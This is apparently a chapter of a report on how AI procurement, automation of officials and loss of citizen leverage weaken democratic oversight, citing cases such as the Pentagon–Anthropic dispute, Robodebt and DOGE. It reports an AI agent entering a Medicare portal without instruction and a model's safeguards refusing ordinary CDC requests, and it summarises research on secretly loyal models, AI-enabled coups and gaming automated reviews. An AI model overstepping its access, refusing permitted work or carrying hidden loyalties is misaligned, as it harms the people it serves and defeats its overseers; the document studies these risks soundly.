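An agency that buys access to a closed AI model usually cannot examine its training data or its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Trade secrecy can also keep the people a system affects from learning how it works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence although the defendant could not find out how a company's software had calculated his risk of reoffending. Classification hides further information, including the test the US government uses to decide which AI models to review.

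In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that opaque models, barriers to access and the number of decisions together overwhelm oversight bodies. They call the result "unauditable authority". The number of decisions alone can be enough, since an official who spent ten minutes checking each of a million decisions would need about a century of full-time work. The paper identifies this risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

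Legislators have even fewer people, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. OpenAI told the Australian public that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, partly using its own models. At that rate, a year of searching would cost more than $180 million, over a fifth of the Government Accountability Office's annual budget. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Members could not repeat the search, so they had to rely on his statement.

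### Why agencies stay with a supplier

Once an agency has built its work around one supplier, leaving is expensive because the agency has to move data, retrain staff and repeat security checks. If a rival would charge £10 million a year, switching would cost £12 million, and the agency would use the new system for four years, the current supplier can charge almost £13 million a year before switching would save money. In general, the current supplier can charge more per year than a rival by up to the cost of switching divided by the number of years the new system would be used.

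The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers changed provider in a year. A low starting price can make it easy for customers to become dependent on a supplier. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer to all three branches of government, including Congress.

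Losing in-house skill makes it harder to switch suppliers, because officials who no longer run a system forget how it works and eventually cannot judge a rival's offer. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half of the posts advertised in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024.

A supplier can use the same advantage to demand favorable terms as well as a higher price, since the agency will accept conditions that are less burdensome than leaving. The difficulty of leaving also limits legislators. A committee that dislikes a contract can threaten to cancel it, but neither the agency nor the supplier will take the threat seriously if cancellation would stop benefit payments for months.

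### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI companies' contracts usually restrict how customers may use a model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that when governments buy frontier AI, such built-in limits shift authority over public values from elected officials to developers. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when safeguards written for the general public briefly caused a commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, to refuse some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

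The dispute with the Pentagon was much larger. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military version of Anthropic's rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see directly how the department used Claude.

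In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

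Dario Amodei argued in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also wrote that AI had enabled forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

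Hegseth had threatened two nearly opposite punishments. He would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and in early March formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

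The Pentagon could not quickly stop using Claude. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post citing CNBC, says the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

The two statutes led to two lawsuits with different results. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page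 memorandum, and it had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it.

A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this statute as covering risks without malicious intent. The majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. The majority also found that the department had acted because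 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the motive on essentially the same facts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures.

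The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies could now use the same designation power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. If they do, companies will be less willing to set such restrictions, and more will depend on what the executive considers lawful.

### Who should set the limits

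A company knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do, and it is normally free to refuse a sale. But nobody elected its managers, and they can easily drop the limits they set. A company's refusal also matters only while the government has no good substitute, and Hegseth said that he had many.

The Pentagon reasonably objects to limits set by a supplier. A commander should not discover in the middle of an operation that a company considers the operation a breach of contract. Unlike the company, the president is elected, and allowing "any lawful use" sounds like deference to Congress, which writes the laws.

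An "any lawful use" clause would let the executive set many of its own limits, because Congress has left much of this area unregulated. When the dispute began, no federal statute specifically banned lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. American intelligence agencies can also buy commercial data about Americans, according to a report declassified in 2023. AI makes it far easier to combine such data into profiles of individuals.

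The legislature should decide which uses to forbid altogether, because surveillance of citizens is a question of rights and a statute binds every department and supplier, including suppliers that would never object. The Pentagon could then write operating rules within the statute, and companies could say what their models cannot do reliably. Congress may be too slow or too divided to act, as it has been on AI safety. Anthropic's refusal at least made the disagreement public. If the company had quietly accepted the clause, or the Pentagon the two limits, Congress would have had no part in the decision.

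### Agreements and contracts in Britain

The British government has signed general agreements with AI companies, including one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI agreement covers the use of AI in public services, investment in data centres and cooperation with the government's AI Security Institute. The government published both texts, and neither is legally binding.

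Members of Parliament could read the agreements and question ministers about them, but could not vote on them. A treaty with another country must normally lie before Parliament for 21 sitting days before the government can ratify it. This rule does not apply to a memorandum with a company. That is defensible for a non-binding document, but such a document can still influence what the government later buys. Parliament also did not see the discussions around the agreements. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had discussed giving everyone in the country access to a paid version of ChatGPT, at a possible cost of £2 billion, though nothing came of the idea.

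Contracts matter more because they commit public money and are hard to leave. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs England's health service, chose a group led by the American data company Palantir to build a platform connecting hospital data, for up to £330 million over seven years. It published the contract with 417 of the 586 pages completely blacked out, according to the Good Law Project, a campaign group. Members of Parliament knew the price and the supplier but could not read most of the terms. Some secrecy protects legitimate interests, such as a bidder's pricing, but that probably does not justify blacking out 417 full pages.

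Britain also requires central government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in important decisions. The Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the public register in January 2025. The committee could see that the register was incomplete, but it could not tell from the register which systems were missing.

### Whether citizens accept decisions made with AI

People may accept decisions made with AI even when their representatives cannot check them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by politicians working with one. Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic and decisions by AI alone the least legitimate overall. They rated joint decisions about as highly as those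 by politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch citizens' trust in algorithmic decisions with scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than giving access to the algorithm did. Acceptance also depends on the alternative. In a 2021 experiment on traffic policing, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found some evidence that Black Americans preferred automated enforcement when the police force had few Black officers.

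These experiments used imaginary cases, and people may react differently when a system refuses their own claim. They also measured trust rather than accountability. People could trust a well-explained decision made by a badly supervised system, and that trust would reduce the pressure on legislators to supervise it. But participants preferred politicians who use AI to AI alone, which suggests that people still want someone they can hold responsible.

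### The reply that audit is enough

Governments have always bought things that legislators do not understand. Few members of Congress could explain how a submarine's reactor works, and the secrecy around atomic energy was stricter than any around AI. Legislators rely on auditors to check whether a system works, what it costs and whether the agency followed the rules.

This is a good reply for many AI purchases, because an auditor can test a model's results without opening the model. If an auditor picks 400 refused claims at random and doctors find that 20 were wrongly refused, the auditor can say with reasonable confidence that between 3 and 7 percent of all refusals were wrong. Auditors can also expose dependence on suppliers, although exposing it does not end it. Such dependence is older than AI. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon relied heavily on contractors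 to maintain its F-35 fighter jets and lacked technical data it needed to do more of the work itself.

But audits are slow, and a supplier may replace a model several times while an auditor is still writing about the first version. Australia's faulty automated system for recovering welfare debts ran for years before the government abandoned it. Auditors also cannot decide which uses of a model a democracy should allow, which is what the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about.

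Auditors also need a right to see records, which usually comes from a contract or from a law covering public bodies. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working for OpenAI, not for Services Australia, so no purchase contract gave Australian auditors access to its records.

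## What happens when AI replaces the officials who apply and check the rules

Audits often start because someone inside an agency noticed a problem. Officials who apply a rule see what it does to people long before a parliament does, and can act on what they see. An agency that replaces them with software loses those observers, even if oversight laws stay the same.

### What officials can do

In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of several hundred people connected with Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee in 1973.

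Walters could refuse because the order had to go through him. Suppose software had been choosing which tax returns to audit. Dean would have needed only one person to change the selection criteria, and the auditors would have received names without knowing why. An official can also delay an order by asking for it in writing or seeking a lawyer's opinion, whereas software carries it out at once. Auditors who had never heard of the order could not leak it or testify about it. They could still close a harmless file, but only if the agency hadn't automated that step too. The software might keep a perfect record of the change, but the record would help only if someone outside the agency knew about it and had the right to read it.

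Keeping a person at the end of the process doesn't restore all of this. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and fraud detection in countries ranging from the United States to China. In both democracies and autocracies, they found staff who followed the rules so poorly that human oversight was meaningless, and systems that split responsibility among so many parties that no one clearly held it. They chose six well-documented systems, so their study can't show how common these failures are.

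The person at the end of an automated decision may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites the same worry about doctors who work with opaque software. It also cites the legal scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot do the checking that oversight policies expect, and that these policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate.

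Officials are an imperfect check. They are unelected and can obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose, and they often go along with unlawful policies.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced officials' checks with a simple calculation. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight because the law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual income that employers had declared to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why online, the software usually spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and sent a demand for repayment for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid.

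Someone might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and report no income for the other half. Their average over the year is $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the software would use this average to calculate an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights without work. The person would owe $2,600 plus a 10 percent penalty, even though they had reported their income correctly.

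Compliance officers used to catch such errors by contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week and deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with. These figures come from the royal commission's overview, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

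In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law, and he agreed that they should work on it. But the proposal that ministers approved on 25 March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. The commission thought that a bill would "certainly have encountered parliamentary and public opposition". The omission therefore kept parliament from deciding whether to allow averaging, which was its decision to make.

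The other checks failed for nearly five years:

- Newspapers reported wrong debts from December 2016, and the national council of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain the error. Ministers attacked the critics.
- A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 that it was taking money from people who did not owe it. The scheme continued.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice. Senior officials told him that the department had changed the plan after the 2014 warning, which was untrue. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules matched the law, and ministers cited his report against everyone who questioned them, including a Senate committee.
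- Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging proved nothing. The department corrected those cases and ignored the reasoning, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions.
- A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 said that the method was unlawful. Officials never asked for a final version.

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and the government stopped using it that way in November. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*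 (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

A royal commission came only after a change of government, and it reported in July 2023, more than eight years after the first legal warning. Punishment has taken even longer. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared four others, including Morrison, and referred nobody to prosecutors, because prosecutors could not use key admissions in criminal court.

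Robodebt needed only a few senior officials to cooperate or look away, whereas under the old process hundreds of compliance officers would have had to raise debts they could see were doubtful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority kept its officials but let a model choose many of the families they investigated. Parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must repay any they were not entitled to. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received no explanation of why a score was high.

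The penalties caused most of the harm. Under a rule that critics called "all or nothing", a parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family could owe €20,000 because it could not prove a €300 payment. Parents lost homes and jobs. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensation was costing billions of euros.

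In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the benefits of about 230 families in 2014 without good evidence. Also in 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her managers set the memo aside, and members of parliament did not see it until October 2020. The Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019.

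The truth came out because two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions while journalists and the families' lawyer found documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed officials, ministers, judges and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, more than six years after the 2014 cases. Elections were already due that March, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after them.

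The two governments bypassed parliament in different ways. Australian ministers avoided asking for a law, while Dutch legislators approved the harsh rules but then could not see how officials applied them. Neither government needed advanced AI, since Robodebt used division and the Dutch model only ranked applications.

### American agencies since 2025

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office, with Elon Musk as its leading figure. More than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025 and fewer than 70,000 joined. Most took offers to resign or retire, so AI did not replace them one for one. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit agencies from within. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

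A DOGE engineer built an AI tool to pick out contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported in June 2025 that the tool processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and sometimes invented the price, listing some $35,000 contracts at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. The department said its staff reviewed the results. In another case, court records showed DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related to diversity. A judge had already ruled in July 2025 that the mass cancellation of grants probably violated authors' freedom of speech.

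DOGE also wanted AI to help remove half of all federal regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of housing rules in under two weeks. Employees said it had misread the law in several places. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough". Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, answer comments and give reasons that a court can review. These duties still apply when software writes the draft, but courts review only the rules that somebody challenges.

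In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share their data more freely. A judge blocked DOGE's access to Social Security records, but the Supreme Court lifted her order in June. In August Social Security's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security. In January 2026 the government admitted to the court that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside service. In November 2025 another judge blocked the tax agency from giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers. Like Walters, Borges and the housing employees objected from inside the government, and an agency with fewer employees has fewer people who might object.

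White House guidance from April 2025 requires human oversight and a way to appeal when AI has a major effect on people's rights, but agencies can waive these requirements. The Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at eleven agencies in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before.

### An AI minister and AI-drafted laws

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot, Diella, minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. The constitution requires ministers to be adult citizens, so the decree made Rama responsible for Diella, and parliament gained no new minister to question. In December prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency that had built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. There is little public evidence that Diella has decided any contract.

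The United Arab Emirates has planned to go further. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to draft laws and suggest changes to existing ones, and expected it to cut drafting time by up to 70 percent. The government also planned to give an AI system an advisory seat in the cabinet from January 2026. The country's national council can discuss bills but cannot block them, so faster drafting takes little power from it. In a country whose parliament can block bills, a ministry that drafts them much faster than members can read them would weaken their review even if no rule changed.

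### How checks can teach the next government

An honest government's automated checks can also help a dishonest successor. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this with two players. The "institutions", which could be a legislature or an agency, build the system in good faith. An executive then inherits it, and with probability δ this successor is an autocrat. They move in this order:

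1. Legislators and agencies create safeguards, such as independent reviewers and fast appeals. These take years to build.
2. Under pressure to cut costs, the institutions decide how widely to use AI (its scale, x) and how far to standardise the tests its decisions must pass (codification, s).
3. The successor takes office and uses whatever is there.

Agencies codify a language model's output because it is uncertain and they cannot defend a guess in court. They add thresholds, rules and records that sort every proposed action into "pass" or "flag". Some actions are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and the law on others is in dispute. Autocrats can break the rules openly, which succeeds with probability F₀, or they can draft an order whose legality is disputed, see whether the review flags it, reword it and try again.

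Peterson's example is a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. In an ordinary agency, the leader must persuade many officers to bend the rules and give consistent reasons, and any of them might expose the plan. With an automated review, a few loyal staff can revise each file until it passes. In the simplest version of the model, this quieter method succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)), where μ₀ is the weakness that would exist without the system and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system, which depends on the safeguards. If F₀ is the chance that the ordinary method works, the chance that at least one method works is F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs)).

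The table uses invented values, with x = 0.8, μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 0.5.

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 12% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 25% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 36% | 43% |

Some standardisation protects democracy because it exposes blatant abuse. Once most blatant abuse is visible, more standardisation mainly makes it easier to learn what will pass the checks. A government may standardise too much without meaning to, because wide use of AI produces more borderline cases than its reviewers can handle, and stricter rules are the easy way to clear them. A later democratic government may then undo only part of the system, since rebuilding it is expensive.

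The model is theoretical and uses no data, so its results depend on its assumptions. Peterson accepts that the danger can disappear if clearer rules shrink the disputed area fast enough. The model is most useful for separating two things that reforms usually combine. Records that outsiders can inspect reduce the risk, while a fixed pass mark that insiders can test repeatedly raises it. A government could therefore keep full records, limit how often officials may resubmit a decision, and stop the people who run a system from also testing it. Researchers could check the model's prediction that, after a change of government, more contested actions will survive review in heavily automated agencies than in similar agencies with less automation.

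### Systems loyal to a leader

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that anyone who seizes a country has always needed many people to obey. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a small group could seize power without them.

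Researchers describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could have military and government systems built to obey him personally. An AI company's leader, or a few insiders, could secretly make a model loyal to themselves, and the model would pass on that loyalty as it helped to build later models. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that an attacker with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable another force's systems.

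The argument holds only if AI becomes good enough to replace people at most of this work, including the use of force, and governments hand over the work before deciding whom the systems obey. The systems must also do what the leader wants, and rivals must lack AI good enough to detect or resist the attempt. 80,000 Hours thinks even a small force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

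Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, but that record is less reassuring because every past coup needed willing people. The charity also points out that competition between AI companies could keep power spread out. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected online that a usurper would have to trust the AI, which could take power for itself. This might deter a careful leader, especially after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without anyone telling it to. A reckless leader might go ahead anyway, with a worse result.

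Software could also be a better check than people, if its builders made it refuse unlawful orders every time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose something close to this. They want AI developers and governments to agree that systems must not help with coups, to test them for hidden loyalties, and to give several parties access to the strongest ones. Somebody must then decide which orders are unlawful. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause leaves much of that decision to the executive, at least until a court rules. An official can disagree with the executive's lawyers, as the Australian lawyers did in 2014, but a system that takes its view of the law from the executive's lawyers would not. Peterson's quieter method is the more immediate danger because it needs none of this technology, only a disputed law and a review that insiders can test.

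### Whether automated decisions are easier to audit

Human officials disagree with each other and leave poor evidence of their reasons. *Refugee Roulette* (2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same court. Nobody can rerun a judge's decision with a different nationality on the form, but *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) points out that an auditor can do this with software thousands of times in an afternoon.

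The two scandals support them up to a point. Robodebt's single rule made its victims fairly easy to identify, and the government announced refunds within about six months of giving up the method. Dutch officials had treated families in many different ways, so the authorities had to examine claims one by one, which took years. The Dutch data protection authority could also show that the risk model used nationality, because nationality was a listed input, whereas an official's prejudice would have been much harder to prove.

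The Australian Ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules in 2017 and still cleared the scheme. He could see the calculation but received a false account of the legal advice behind it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore went beyond asking for logs. It recommended that agencies open their algorithms to independent experts, tell people in plain language when software makes a decision, and give them a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions, publication of important tribunal rulings, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. Its recommendation that managers listen to frontline staff can work only if the agency still employs them.

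Amsterdam built Smart Check, one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and tested it before relying on it. Early tests showed a bias against people without Dutch citizenship, so the developers adjusted the model. In a 2023 trial on real applications, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than the city's caseworkers at finding problems. The city abandoned the system after the trial.

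## What happens when governments need citizens' work and taxes less

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, keep the economy running and fight wars. Some historians and economists think this dependence explains why rulers gave ordinary people political rights. If so, AI could weaken a parliament that still has all its formal powers, because a government that can raise money and fight without most of its citizens has less reason to listen to their representatives.

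### Why rulers conceded rights

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects to pay for their almost constant wars with each other, because people could hide their goods, refuse to pay taxes or rebel. In return for money and recruits, rulers accepted assemblies, courts and limits on what they could take. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in February 1918, while it was still fighting with a conscript army.

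Tilly also wrote that many states that became independent after 1945 got weapons and money from the United States or the Soviet Union, so they could build strong armies without negotiating with their own taxpayers. In some of them, the army then took power.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could also have calmed unrest with handouts, but they could have stopped paying once the unrest ended. The vote was harder to take back, so extending it made the promise of future redistribution believable.

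In the lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) gives a simple condition for revolt. An elite receives a share θ of all income. A revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys a share μ of output, and the citizens divide the rest. They have 1 − θ without a revolt and 1 − μ after one, so they gain from revolting when θ > μ.

The elite can also use force. If repression costs everyone a share κ of their income, the elite loses κθ. Buying the citizens off costs at least θ − μ, if we ignore the damage taxes do and whether citizens trust the elite to keep paying. The elite therefore prefers force when κθ < θ − μ.

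The table applies this to an economy that produces 100. The numbers are invented, and κ is 40 percent in every row except the fourth, where AI has cut it to 10 percent.

| Situation | Elite income | Output a revolt destroys | Cost of buying citizens off | Cost of repression to the elite | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 30 | 10 | 16 | Concedes |
| Some automation | 45 | 30 | 15 | 18 | Concedes more |
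| Extensive automation | 60 | 30 | 30 | 24 | Represses |
| Some automation, cheap repression | 45 | 30 | 15 | 4.5 | Represses |
| Extensive automation, easily wrecked data centres | 60 | 65 | 0 | 24 | Neither |

A modest rise in inequality helps the citizens here, because they have more to gain from a revolt, so the elite has to offer more. A large rise hurts them even if repression gets no easier, because concessions would cost the elite too much. Acemoglu therefore concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, add that highly unequal societies may switch back and forth between regimes, because heavy redistribution under democracy gives the elite a reason to mount a coup.

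AI could change several of these numbers at once, and in different directions. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would make repression cheaper. Surveillance would also give citizens fewer chances to organise. In Acemoglu's model, this makes them trust handouts less, because they could rarely force the elite to keep paying. They would then insist on the vote, unless repression had become so cheap that the elite didn't need to promise anything.

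The model leaves out strikes, which are a much less dangerous way to put pressure on an elite than a revolt. If a general strike could stop four fifths of output today but only one fifth after automation, most workers would lose that option, though a few would become harder to replace. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers, whose union also wanted limits on automation, struck for three days and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years.

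The model's main weakness is that it compares shares and ignores how well people live. If AI doubled output to 200 and the elite took 60 percent, citizens would have 80 instead of the 60 they had before automation. In the model they are more willing to revolt, though people with comfortable lives may not want to risk them. Acemoglu says that most democratisations in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America took place amid unrest, but he also lists rival theories. In one of them, by Oded Galor and Omer Moav, elites gained from a wider franchise because it went together with investment in workers' skills. AI threatens that motive most directly, since employers who can use AI for skilled work have no need to educate workers.

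### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from governments to the economy and culture. They are not describing a sudden takeover, by AI or by a dictator. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
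3. As AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The damage spreads. A company that grows rich from AI can buy political influence, which can make it richer still.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

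Kulveit and colleagues look at how AI could change the state through taxes, security forces and the law. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages gains less from having educated and productive citizens. A government with automated police and soldiers does not have to worry that they will refuse an order. And if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, the law may become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

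Citizens can lose influence without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't, and a country that gives up AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind other countries. The obvious remedy is to tax AI and share out the money, but citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

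Most of this argument depends on the second step, especially the claim that influence people have without trying may matter more than elections. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this influence is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence", which also makes the claim hard to test. They present public schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, but one of their own sources provides some evidence against this. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Agustina Paglayan argued that rulers often expanded primary schools after internal conflict to teach obedience, which fits fear of revolt better than a need for skilled workers.

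They suggest tracking the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for their work), AI's share of the economy and AI's role in lawmaking. They also propose mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by looking only at incentives. In their view, governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Schools, courts and roads pay for themselves because they make citizens more productive.

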